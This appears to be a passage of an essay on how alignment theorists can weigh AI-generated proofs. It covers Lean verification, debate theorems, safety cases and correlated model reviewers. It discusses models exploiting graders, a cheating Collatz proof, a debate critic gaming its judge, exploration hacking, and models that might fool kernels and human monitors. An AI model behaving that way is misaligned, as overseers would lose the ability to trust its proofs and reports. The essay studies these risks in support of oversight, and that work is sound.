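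The Riemann hypothesis proof went through most of these checks on the day of its announcement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 parts compiled, that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms, and that nanoda and con-leche both accepted the full proof, nanoda in less than half an hour.

### A bet on whether a false proof will fool the experts

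After the Collatz episode, Max von Hippel, who has worked on formal methods for about eight years, made a bet with a co-author who writes and reviews Lean code for a living. Von Hippel wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from two or more experienced Lean programmers. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. The loser pays $256 to a charity of the winner's choice.

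Von Hippel expects AI companies to train models heavily on Lean, because it clearly accepts or rejects every proof. Training against a fixed grader often teaches models to exploit the grader, as MiniMax found with its olympiad proofs, and he sees no reason Lean should be different. His experience in cybersecurity also taught him that nobody can guarantee a system is secure. He worries that a model which has learned to defeat both the kernel and its human monitors would be good at deceiving people in general.

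His co-author also expects more bugs, and expects some models to cheat, but doubts that a false proof would fool experts for two days. Exploiting Lean takes unusual commands, which investigators can often find with a text search. They can safely examine the file Comparator exports because it can't run any code. Lean has many tools for inspecting a proof, and a trick that gets past one will often cause a visible error in another. The fake Collatz proof fits this view, since von Hippel himself says that anyone who reviewed it could see the cheat, and so could Claude.

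The co-author worries more about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, and admits to having thought less about misleading statements. But a misleading statement seems the likelier way for von Hippel to win, because Comparator can't protect against an error in the trusted statement itself. The co-author's argument also depends on experts taking an interest. Dozens would examine a false proof of a famous conjecture within hours, but a new lemma about logical inductors might attract nobody.

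### How much risk remains for an ordinary researcher

Kernel bugs pose little risk to a theorist who uses a current version of Lean. The 2026 bugs required code that a normal proof doesn't contain. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. This could change as companies train models against Lean, but checking a proof of ordinary size with several kernels takes very little effort.

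Unfaithful statements are a much bigger risk. They turned up in a substantial share of cases both in OpenAI's release and in the audit of 26 files, with no sign that anyone meant to deceive. The remaining risk depends mostly on who wrote the statement. In the natural latents case, a researcher had written the statement by hand before the proof existed, and Comparator checked the proof against it. If the same model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof, and nobody reads the definitions or the statement, the kernel's approval shows only that the model proved some statement, which may not be the intended one.

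## If the proof is right, what does it show about real AI systems?

If Lean accepts a proof, and a person has confirmed that the formal statement matches what the theorist meant, then the theorem is true of the debaters, judges or reasoners it defines. How much we can conclude from it about a trained neural network depends on how closely the network fits those definitions, which Lean cannot check.

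### What a guarantee for debate assumes

The debate theorem of Li and colleagues is a useful example because its assumptions are easy to see. In each of d rounds, Bob picks one of Alice's sub-claims at random, and a human judges the last one. If her original answer was wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where ρ is the limit on sensitivity. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, she would lose at least one debate in 64 on average, so 293 debates would catch her at least once with at least 99% probability. With 99 sub-claims per round, checking every possible final sub-claim would take 970,299 checks.

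The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining sub-claims, and right answers to the sub-claims always give the right answer to the claim. For "most published papers support this", the rule is a majority vote. It is hard to think of such a rule for "this research plan is safe".
- The breakdown isn't too sensitive. If an argument has 99 steps and all of them must hold, its sensitivity is 99, and debate saves nothing over checking every step. Ordinary mathematical proofs have this form.
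- Alice can find a suitable breakdown and answer the sub-claims. If she can't, she may lose even when her answer is right, though Bob's chance of catching a wrong answer stays the same.
- The human answers the last question correctly. Li and colleagues build this into their definitions, where the right answer to a question at the bottom of the tree is whatever the human would say.

Bob's role is the easiest to reproduce in practice. He only needs to know how much each sub-claim matters to the result, not which ones are false, so an ordinary program could do the sampling.

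Given its assumption about the human, the theorem shows only that debate leads to the answer people would reach if they had time to judge every sub-claim, and that answer could still be wrong.

### A judge who is wrong one time in a hundred

Suppose the judge gets the final question wrong 1% of the time, at random. Over 293 debates, an honest Alice would then lose at least once with 95% probability, so a single loss would no longer show that Alice's answer was wrong. Counting losses could still distinguish a wrong answer from an honest one, but it would take roughly 1,500 debates in the worst case the theorem allows, where an Alice with a wrong answer loses about 2.5% of debates and an honest one loses 1%. With six rounds, the guaranteed chance of catching a wrong answer is only one in 4,096, which would be very hard to detect given the judge's 1% error rate.

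Real judges are wrong much more often than that, at least about whole debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. The participants then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Initial accuracy was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve.

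This is encouraging for debate as a method, but it doesn't support treating a person as an oracle. The experiment didn't test the small final questions in Li and colleagues' protocol, and people might do better on those.

Companies may also want a model to judge most of the debates, since training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Carro and colleagues had mixed results with model judges. In one comparison, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

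### Does training lead to honest play?

In Li and colleagues' protocol, honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other one does. The guarantee in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* was weaker, because it held only on average over many questions and the winning strategy for one debater, Bob, could depend on the strategy of the other, Alice. Li and colleagues expect the stronger property to make training more stable, but their theorem is only about which strategy wins, so it doesn't show that training will find that strategy.

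Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this missing step in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards and have to work them out from one verdict per round. They prove that in some cases two opposed debaters can never learn to give right answers, while two cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

They also prove that learning can magnify a judge's errors. In ordinary online learning, a learner is told the answer after each guess, and if that feedback is wrong 1% of the time, the learner can eventually get its own error rate down to about 1%. In debate, there are problems on which every learner makes at least on the order of d mistakes for each wrong verdict, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge and can be any constant above 1. If d is 20, a judge who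 is wrong 1% of the time could leave the system wrong 20% of the time, give or take a constant factor.

These are worst cases, and nobody knows whether realistic problems resemble them. Most debate theorems also assume that an AI's advantage over people is computing power. Lechner and colleagues question this assumption too, and think the advantage is more likely to come from facts the AI has learned about the world.

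*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to exploit the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model using the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

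But in early runs, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default outcome. No one could have predicted this from Li and colleagues' theorem, because an oracle gives the same answer however long the argument is.

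The experiment also used a single critique instead of a recursive breakdown, and it had no limit on sensitivity. It is good evidence for the general idea of setting one model against another, which came from theory, but it doesn't test the theorem's assumptions. Jonah Brown-Cohen helped write both papers, so at least one person proving these theorems is also finding out where real training departs from them.

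### Where the proof fits in a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out everything a company would have to show before it could rely on such a theorem. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The company would have to defend four claims:

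1. Training has taught both debaters to play close to the best possible strategy.
2. When they play that well, the system gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small in use, because training continues.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

A proof would supply two parts of this argument: efficient debaters who play close to the best strategy can exist, and their answers match those of an enormously laborious process in which people judge every possible line of argument. The company would still have to show that this process finds the truth. Buhl and colleagues give an example where it might not. A debater could use a word in different senses in two sub-claims, and people who judged each sub-claim separately would accept both.

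Other parts of the case had little or no evidence. Buhl and colleagues cite a result about much simpler games as a reason to think training could find the best strategies, but they acknowledge that theirs is a different kind of game. They left the evidence for stability blank, and Li and colleagues' limit on sensitivity is equivalent to the stability condition. No one knew how to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues expected reliable human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to establish. Biases that people share won't average out during training the way random mistakes should.

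One proof can do little to raise the chance that the whole argument holds. With invented numbers, if each of the four claims had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the whole argument would have a 41% chance of holding. Proving one claim beyond doubt would raise this to 51%.

### Correct results and an overconfident assessment

In Bowkis and colleagues' terms, proving a stated theorem is a crisp task, while deciding whether it applies to a real system is a fuzzy one. Some fuzzy tasks are not a problem. For example, people can easily tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though they would struggle to define a bus. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think this is often the case when people judge what research implies about a future AI system.

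Their historical example is the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Experiments and a better theory eventually corrected the mistake. There may not be time to correct a mistaken safety assessment, since a company might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

They also warn that an assessment can be badly overconfident even if all the results in it are correct. Suppose a company has five arguments that its system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about one in 3,000. But if all five assume, for example, that training finds the best strategy, and that assumption has a 15% chance of being false, the chance that all five fail is at least 15%.

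Theoretical work on debate shares an assumption of this kind. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate treated human judgement as a black-box oracle, and theirs does too. Systematic errors in human judgement would undermine all of these theorems, so several correct theorems about debate are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent results.

Debate isn't yet a good way to check the overall assessment either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing protocols combine sub-claims by simple rules, which don't account for evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason.

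Resolution is more optimistic about automating this kind of research because it plans to screen the results with both proofs and experiments. Its founders expect their theorems to describe toy versions of real training, so an experiment could always add to the confidence from a proof.

The optimism and the warning are compatible. Theory can't establish whether a system is safe, but it can replace a vague question, such as whether debate makes systems honest, with narrower ones about judges and training. Researchers can then answer some of those with experiments like the one by Kenton and colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues say that breaking up a fuzzy question helps as long as people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. But the two groups of authors overlap, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent opinions. Geoffrey Irving belongs to both groups, and Jacob Pfau, another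 author of the warning, is on Resolution's founding team.

### Do idealised models describe real systems at all?

Debate theorists at least describe a procedure that somebody can run. Agent foundations, the study of what agents, goals and rational beliefs are in general, usually starts further from real systems. It includes logical induction and much of the work on natural latents.

One critic compares agent foundations to string theory. The critic says string theorists try to understand particles by reasoning about extreme energies, while agent foundations researchers try to understand agency by reasoning about extreme intelligence, and neither group is quite doing mathematics. The critic wants testable predictions about current AI systems, and thinks the field's long failure to produce any is a sign that its idealised models may be irrelevant.

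A researcher replied that most people in the field don't work by imagining superintelligences, and that they aim for a theory that does make predictions about current systems. For example, the researcher had used Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The researcher predicted that language models would do reasonably well on sequences drawn from this theory without special training, and they did in an experiment.

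This is only a weak test, because a model trained to predict almost every kind of text might do fairly well on such sequences even if the theory doesn't explain why. The researcher also called the connection loose and was looking for a better example. The critic seems right that the field's record is limited so far, but some of its theorems are easier to connect to real systems than others.

The natural latents theorem allows for errors, unlike a theorem that holds only for a perfect reasoner, so an experimenter could in principle estimate those errors for a variable inside a real network and calculate a numerical guarantee. With the present constant of 96, that guarantee would usually be very weak.

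### Why feedback is weaker for concepts

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* explains why disputes like this are hard to settle. It groups research by how people can evaluate it. Some work has a single number to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people also have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but they can check their interpretation with further experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can only think and argue about a claim.

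Carlsmith classifies research by how its results can be checked, not by how much insight it requires. He wouldn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Much of alignment research is normal science by this standard, and researchers can run experiments on AI models far faster than biologists can on animals. But Carlsmith counts formalizing concepts and writing safety cases as conceptual research.

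A proof assistant can check the proof of an alignment theorem, but choosing the definitions and interpreting the result are conceptual work. People have a poor record of evaluating such work, as the long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest.

One of Carlsmith's readers objected that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. The reader had found two very different figures for how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters. Repeating the experiments would give the same two figures, because one measurement rested on a wrong assumption. It was probably a measurement of how quickly the neurotransmitter left the gap between cells, which is not the same as reabsorption. Carlsmith agreed that noticing this takes conceptual thought, but replied that biologists can test the explanation once someone suggests it.

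The reader wasn't satisfied, because a person can't check an AI system's assurance that nothing important is missing. This is a serious problem for anyone who asks a language model whether a theorem's assumptions cover everything that matters about real training.

Conceptual work can become testable later. Carlsmith counts the original 2018 proposal for debate as conceptual research, and by 2026 Kenton and colleagues could train a capable model with a version of it. A proof assistant can check a proof the same day, but a theorist might still wait years to learn whether an idea was good.

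### Assumptions on demand

Language models make this imbalance worse by making it easier to find assumptions that imply a desired conclusion. A theorist whose proof fails can ask a model what extra condition would fix it and get several suggestions within minutes. When each attempt took weeks, theorists could try only a few sets of assumptions and had plenty of time to consider whether they were realistic.

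Suppose a theorist wants to prove that a system will give wrong answers at most 1% of the time in use. A language model suggests assuming that the system is wrong at most 0.5% of the time in tests, and that its error rate in use is at most 0.5 percentage points higher than in tests. The theorem follows by adding the two numbers, and Lean would accept it. Both assumptions are stated openly and sound modest, but the second rules out the main worry about advanced AI, which is that a system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

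In a longer proof, the same assumption might be a technical condition that nobody recognises as the whole problem. The theorem would also be weak evidence if the theorist had tried 20 sets of assumptions and kept the one that worked. The result is much more informative if the assumptions were chosen beforehand, based on what was known about training.

Models could be just as useful for finding out which assumptions a result needs. In a result of this kind, Li and colleagues proved that any protocol that only questions a black-box judge needs on the order of ρ^d questions to reliably find a flawed sub-claim, so no other protocol of this type can do much better than theirs.

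Unrealistic assumptions are less of a problem in a proof like this. To make their result stronger, Li and colleagues gave the checker an honest Bob and a view of the whole tree of sub-claims, which is more help than it would get in a real debate. If the task takes that much work even with this help, it will take at least as much without it. The way around the result is to drop the black-box assumption, for example by using some knowledge of how people reach their judgements. Li and colleagues leave open how to do that.

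## How much weight should a researcher give a model's suggestion?

A theorist usually has to decide whether to build on a model's suggestion before anybody has checked it fully. Rough probabilities make that decision easier and show which further check would be most useful. Most of the numbers in this section are illustrative, and a theorist should replace them with their own estimates.

### A worked estimate

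Suppose a model offers a lemma with an informal proof. A good starting point is the base rate, the share of comparable past cases that turned out correct. Feng and colleagues graded 63 of 200 answers as technically correct, so this example uses a base rate of 0.315. The error rates of the two checks below are invented.

The theorist runs a numerical test that every true claim passes and 30% of false ones pass. Of 200 claims, all 63 true ones pass, and so do about 41 of the 137 false ones. A claim that passes is therefore true with probability 63/104, or about 0.61.

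A second model then reviews the claim. It accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, which leaves about 57 true claims and 25 false ones, so the probability rises only from 0.61 to about 0.70. The value of a check depends on how much more often it accepts true claims than false ones. This ratio is 3.3 for the numerical test and only 1.5 for the second model. A rejection would have been more informative, because it would have lowered the probability to 0.28.

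Even 0.70 is too high if the second model misses the same errors as the first. Suppose both models misread half of the remaining false claims in the same way, so the second accepts all of those and 60% of the rest. The probability is then 0.63, barely higher than before the review. The base rate already includes one model's approval, since all 200 answers had passed Aletheia's own check.

The starting point makes a big difference:

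| Claim | Starting probability | After the numerical test | After the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-page proof of a famous conjecture | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| An answer like those in the Erdős study | 0.315 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| A clearly stated lemma, from a strong model of late 2026 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

A researcher can easily choose the wrong base rate. The Erdős study also reported 13 good answers out of 700 problems, but as *From Solvers to Research* explains, 13/700 isn't a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 answers came from the literature and some of the 700 problems weren't really open.

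### What a second opinion is worth in practice

A real model's approval can be weaker evidence than in this example. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports a test on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, of which 35 were valid. The reviewer was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model chosen because it was weak for the task, and it had to accept at least 95% of the valid solutions. A single judgement did no better than accepting everything. Voting over 16 judgements rejected 36% of the invalid solutions. OSVerify, a tool in which one agent proposes errors and another decides whether each is real, rejected 62% using the same model after some extra training.

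If the probability starts at 0.315, approval by the 16 votes would raise it to about 0.41, while approval by OSVerify would raise it to about 0.54 and rejection by OSVerify would lower it to about 0.04.

The notes also describe a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the draft in twelve rounds and found no error. OSVerify then found one that affected three places. With the invented rates of 90% and 60%, twelve independent approvals would have raised a claim's probability from 0.315 to 0.98. The tool's developers chose which cases to report, so this case doesn't show how often twelve reviews fail, but it is a good reason not to treat repeated approvals as independent.

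Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much models' errors overlap when they judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The correlation here was 0.56, so the three models provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1.8.

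Using models from different companies didn't help much, because they shared errors about as often as models from the same company. These judgements were of general answers rather than research proofs, so the exact figures may not apply to proofs.

In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician in Paris, describes a sensible way to use reviews by models. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct, but their objections often save him time.

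### Valid, faithful and true of the world

The estimate so far covers only whether the mathematics is right. To draw a conclusion about AI, a theorist needs to know three separate things: whether the proof is valid, whether the statement matches what they meant, and whether the mathematics fits the world. People often treat these as one question when they call a result "verified".

Suppose the proof is valid with probability 0.99. If it is, the statement is faithful with probability 0.8, and if both hold, the mathematics fits the world with probability 0.5. The chance that all three hold is 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.4. A perfect proof check would change 0.99 to 1 and leave the total at about 0.4. Raising faithfulness to 0.95 would bring the total to 0.47, and raising fit to 0.75 instead would bring it to 0.59.

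A researcher has some evidence for choosing the number for faithfulness. In the Erdős study, only 13 of the 63 valid answers (21%) addressed the intended question, though nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions. In OpenAI's October release, the Lean code stated the paper's main theorem in about 87% of cases. Nobody has comparable figures for fit, and many theorists would rather not guess, but leaving fit out of the calculation is the same as setting it to 1.

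Demski divides the problem slightly differently in *what comes with cheap math*. He asks whether the Lean code matches the written explanation, whether the explanation matches the intuition he was trying to express, and whether the intuition matches reality. The first two are both parts of faithfulness. If each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance of faithfulness is about 80%, even though neither part looks worrying by itself.

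Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, recommends having a proof assistant check the proof while a person checks the statement, definitions and assumptions, which are much shorter. He considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof. His advice is good for faithfulness but helps less with fit.

### Matching the check to the suggestion

When a person can check a suggestion in minutes, the model's reliability hardly matters. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map has a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant (roughly, the factor by which the map stretches small volumes), then another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample is an explicit map in three complex dimensions. Anyone with a computer algebra program can confirm that its determinant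 is a nonzero constant and that it sends two different points to the same place. People verified it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day.

Bad counterexamples also usually waste little of a researcher's time. In *Thoughts on the future of type theory in mathematics* (2026), Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, describes asking a language model for a counterexample while revising her textbook on category theory. The model cited an exercise in her own book that doesn't exist, then offered several constructions that didn't meet the definition. Riehl knew the subject well enough to reject them all. She made her own counterexamples and had an AI system check them in Lean.

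An informal proof takes hours to check, so whether to check it depends on what the theorist will build on it. Suppose a lemma is right with probability 0.70, reading its proof takes four hours, and a careful reader catches nine errors in ten. Reading the proof is worthwhile if an error would waste more than about 15 hours of later work, since 0.3 × 0.9 × 15 is about 4. The theorist therefore needs to read the proof of a lemma that will support two months of work, but can leave the proof of one used only in a side remark unread if they say they haven't checked it.

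The standard should also rise with the number of suggestions a result depends on. If a theorem needs five lemmas, each right with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.59. But much of what a model produces turns out to be unnecessary. In one run of Pharos, a system of cooperating agents, the agents' own checker accepted 273 intermediate facts on the way to a new proof in algebraic geometry, and the final proof used four of them. It makes sense to wait until the proof is finished and then read those four carefully.

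Testing a definition or a link between formalisms may take months, because the only real test is whether it keeps giving sensible answers as people use it. Testing can be quicker if the definition or link helps with problems people already had. Two mathematicians, A. Shelley and H. Bosch, suspected that a problem about balanced networks of lines had something in common with one about colliding particles. They asked Pharos for a common framework, and in under an hour it wrote a definition that covered both. It then used the framework to improve bounds they cared about, including lowering one from 8 to 3.98. Shelley and Bosch spent several days simplifying the proof, but the improved bounds had already given them a good reason to take the definition seriously.

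An alignment theorist who asks a model for a definition of deception can't judge the answer by whether it improves a bound. A model can produce ten definitions in an afternoon that may all fit the examples in the prompt. Terence Tao's rule of thumb, quoted by The Decoder, is that the amount of automation people can use before it produces slop is roughly proportional to how strictly they verify the output. By that rule, a theorist can ask for a thousand counterexamples but should probably ask for only as many definitions as they can think hard about.

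### Mathematics as a sign of careful thought

Readers who hadn't checked a piece of work used to treat difficult mathematics as a sign that its author had thought hard. Demski gives the example of an economist who publishes an impressive mathematical model. Building one used to take so much effort that the economist had probably considered the problem at length, even if the model was flawed. Now that a language model will write the mathematics for any idea, impressive mathematics is weaker evidence of thought.

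In a made-up example, half the papers in a field are careful. If 80% of careful papers and 10% of careless ones contain impressive mathematics, finding it in a paper raises the chance that the paper is careful from 50% to 89%. If the figures are instead 95% and 70%, the chance rises only to 58%.

*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) already provides some evidence of this change. Kretschmer reviewed for SODA 2027, an algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were poor and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were obviously bad, but the rest were harder to spot. Experts gave one of these good scores after reading its polished opening pages, and didn't notice that the later proofs had no substance.

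Lean code can be just as misleading to someone who sees only that it compiles. In *Vibe Formalisation and Slop Mathematics*, Tanswell (2026) discusses people who use language models to put crank mathematics into Lean. Eric Vergo, a former mechanical engineer who describes himself as barely a mathematician, deliberately made an example in November 2025. Claude Code worked for about 100 hours and produced more than 3,000 lines of Lean about Chebyshev polynomials, with documentation, a research paper and a website. All the code compiled, but Vergo couldn't say whether it captured the result he had in mind.

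A better sign of careful thought is that the author can explain which assumption the theorem depends on, give an example where the theorem fails without it, and say what observation would show that the theorem doesn't apply.

### Should proofs by AI meet a higher standard?

Riehl proposes that mathematicians shouldn't count an AI-generated text as a proof unless it comes as both ordinary prose and a complete formalization, and human experts have vetted both after a proof assistant accepts the formal version. She worries about "vibe proving", producing clearly written arguments with subtle errors, because editors in fields like hers already struggle to find referees for long technical papers.

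Timothy Chow objected in *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), a thread on a forum for Lean users, that this might be a double standard. He wrote that the origin of a properly checked argument shouldn't matter. He also doubted that anyone could separate human proofs from AI proofs, and recalled serving on a prize committee that honoured a proof that relied on a computer algebra notebook. A strict rule might also encourage lying, if only people who admitted to using a language model had to spend months on formalization. Another participant had met a mathematician who hid that a key idea in his thesis came from a model.

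Riehl replied that the higher standard is deliberate. A human author can often supply a missing argument, and when a human proof contains a mistake, the theorem is often true anyway. In *Emily Riehl, proof validation of AI-generated math* (Blanchard, 2025), a discussion among category theorists, Matteo Capucci similarly argued that human mathematicians have training that others recognise and risk their reputations when they publish.

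In effect, Riehl and Capucci are saying that a human proof needs less checking because it is more likely to be correct to begin with. That is reasonable as long as human proofs are more reliable, but the gap has narrowed since 2025 and will differ between authors. It also disappears when a human author signs a proof they haven't understood. It would be better to decide how much checking a proof needs by asking who has understood it than by asking who wrote it.

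Formalization also takes much less work than it did when Chow raised his concern. Riehl and a colleague once spent three months, part-time, formalizing a result that takes less than a page in prose. By July 2026, Buzzard could ask for a Lean version of a new counterexample and get one in four hours. Where a full formalization would still take too much work, Tao suggests formalizing only the most intricate part of an argument and using traditional methods to justify the lemmas it relies on. This would suit many alignment papers, which often combine one difficult step with standard information theory.

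Riehl's rule is more useful for deciding what to publish than for deciding what is true. Lorell's proof of the natural latents conjecture would have failed it because he gave no prose version, though the theorem is almost certainly true. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further in *The Industrialization of Noise*, arguing that people should believe a theorem only after mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed it. That seems too strict for a theorem whose formal statement people have checked, but it describes fairly well what a theorist needs before adapting a proof to a new problem.

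The category theorists described a limitation that matters more for alignment. Kevin Carlson expected a result's importance to be much harder to verify than its correctness, and noted that language models tend to exaggerate importance. John Baez warned that if formal proofs bring rewards, people will produce huge numbers of rigorous proofs of boring results.

### The value of finding the proof

Tao gives a different reason for caution in the thread about Riehl's rule. While looking for a proof, mathematicians try several strategies, compare them with earlier work and learn from the ones that fail. They get most of the benefit themselves, but they pass some of it on to readers in how they organise and explain the result. A machine's proof can be completely correct without providing any of these benefits.

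Vergo answered that a language model's failed attempts are all text, so people could save and study them. Tao partly agreed, saying that in his work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions, he had sometimes found the intermediate attempts more interesting than the final results. But the record is valuable only if someone reads it, and a theorist who already has a finished proof has little reason to do so.

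In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that people without the relevant understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply ask for answers. An alignment theorist who is still choosing definitions can discover that one is wrong by spending a week failing to prove something. If a model quickly supplies a proof, the theorist may never learn this. It is probably worth trying an important problem by hand for a while before giving it to a model, even if the model is certain to be faster.

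### Accepting, parking or rejecting a suggestion

A theorist can put all this into practice with a short procedure:

1. Write down exactly what the suggestion claims and what will depend on it. If neither the theorist nor the model can make it precise, park it as an analogy.
2. Run the cheapest check that could refute it. If the claim fails, reject it, but keep any part that is useful by itself.
3. Estimate validity, faithfulness and fit separately, and work on whichever leaves the most doubt for the intended use. A lemma inside a longer proof doesn't need to fit the world, but the final theorem does.
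4. Accept the suggestion for a particular use. A probability of 0.7 may be enough to explore an idea for a day. Before months of work depend on a result, a person should have read its statement and definitions, and either read the proof carefully or had Lean check it.
5. Park everything else, with a note of the missing check and a date for doing it. Until then, no other result should rely on it.

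Parking is the step people are most likely to skip. A plausible but unproved lemma left in a shared document soon looks established, especially to a model given the document as context for the next question.

### Disclosing the model's part

When a paper discloses how AI was used, readers can decide for themselves how likely its results are to be correct before checking them. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, looked at 152 new papers from one week in September 2026. Of these, 56% had no statement about AI, and in 35% the authors reported using it for the mathematics itself. He recommends naming the models, the sections or lemmas they contributed to, and what they did there, such as exploring, proving or reviewing. He also recommends that authors who used no AI say so.

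The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, warns that plausible but wrong arguments are a danger in formalizations as well as in prose. According to The Next Web, it calls on mathematicians to disclose all the AI tools they use and to stay personally responsible for their results.

SODA required a disclosure statement, but Kretschmer found that few authors gave enough detail for it to be useful. Publishing every conversation discloses too much, and one participant in the Lean thread compared it to publishing a whole search history. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which makes recommendations to AI companies based on more than 600 survey replies, includes two items that alignment theorists could easily adopt: how far the result has been formalized, and how many comparable problems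 the model tried and failed to solve.

A good statement about a lemma invented by a model might read: "GPT-6 Astra proposed Lemma 3 and proved it on the fifth attempt, after we weakened the statement twice. Claude Opus 5.5 formalized the proof. We wrote the Lean statement ourselves and tested its definitions on two examples, but we have not read the Lean proof. No model helped us choose the assumptions, and we have not tested whether trained systems satisfy them."
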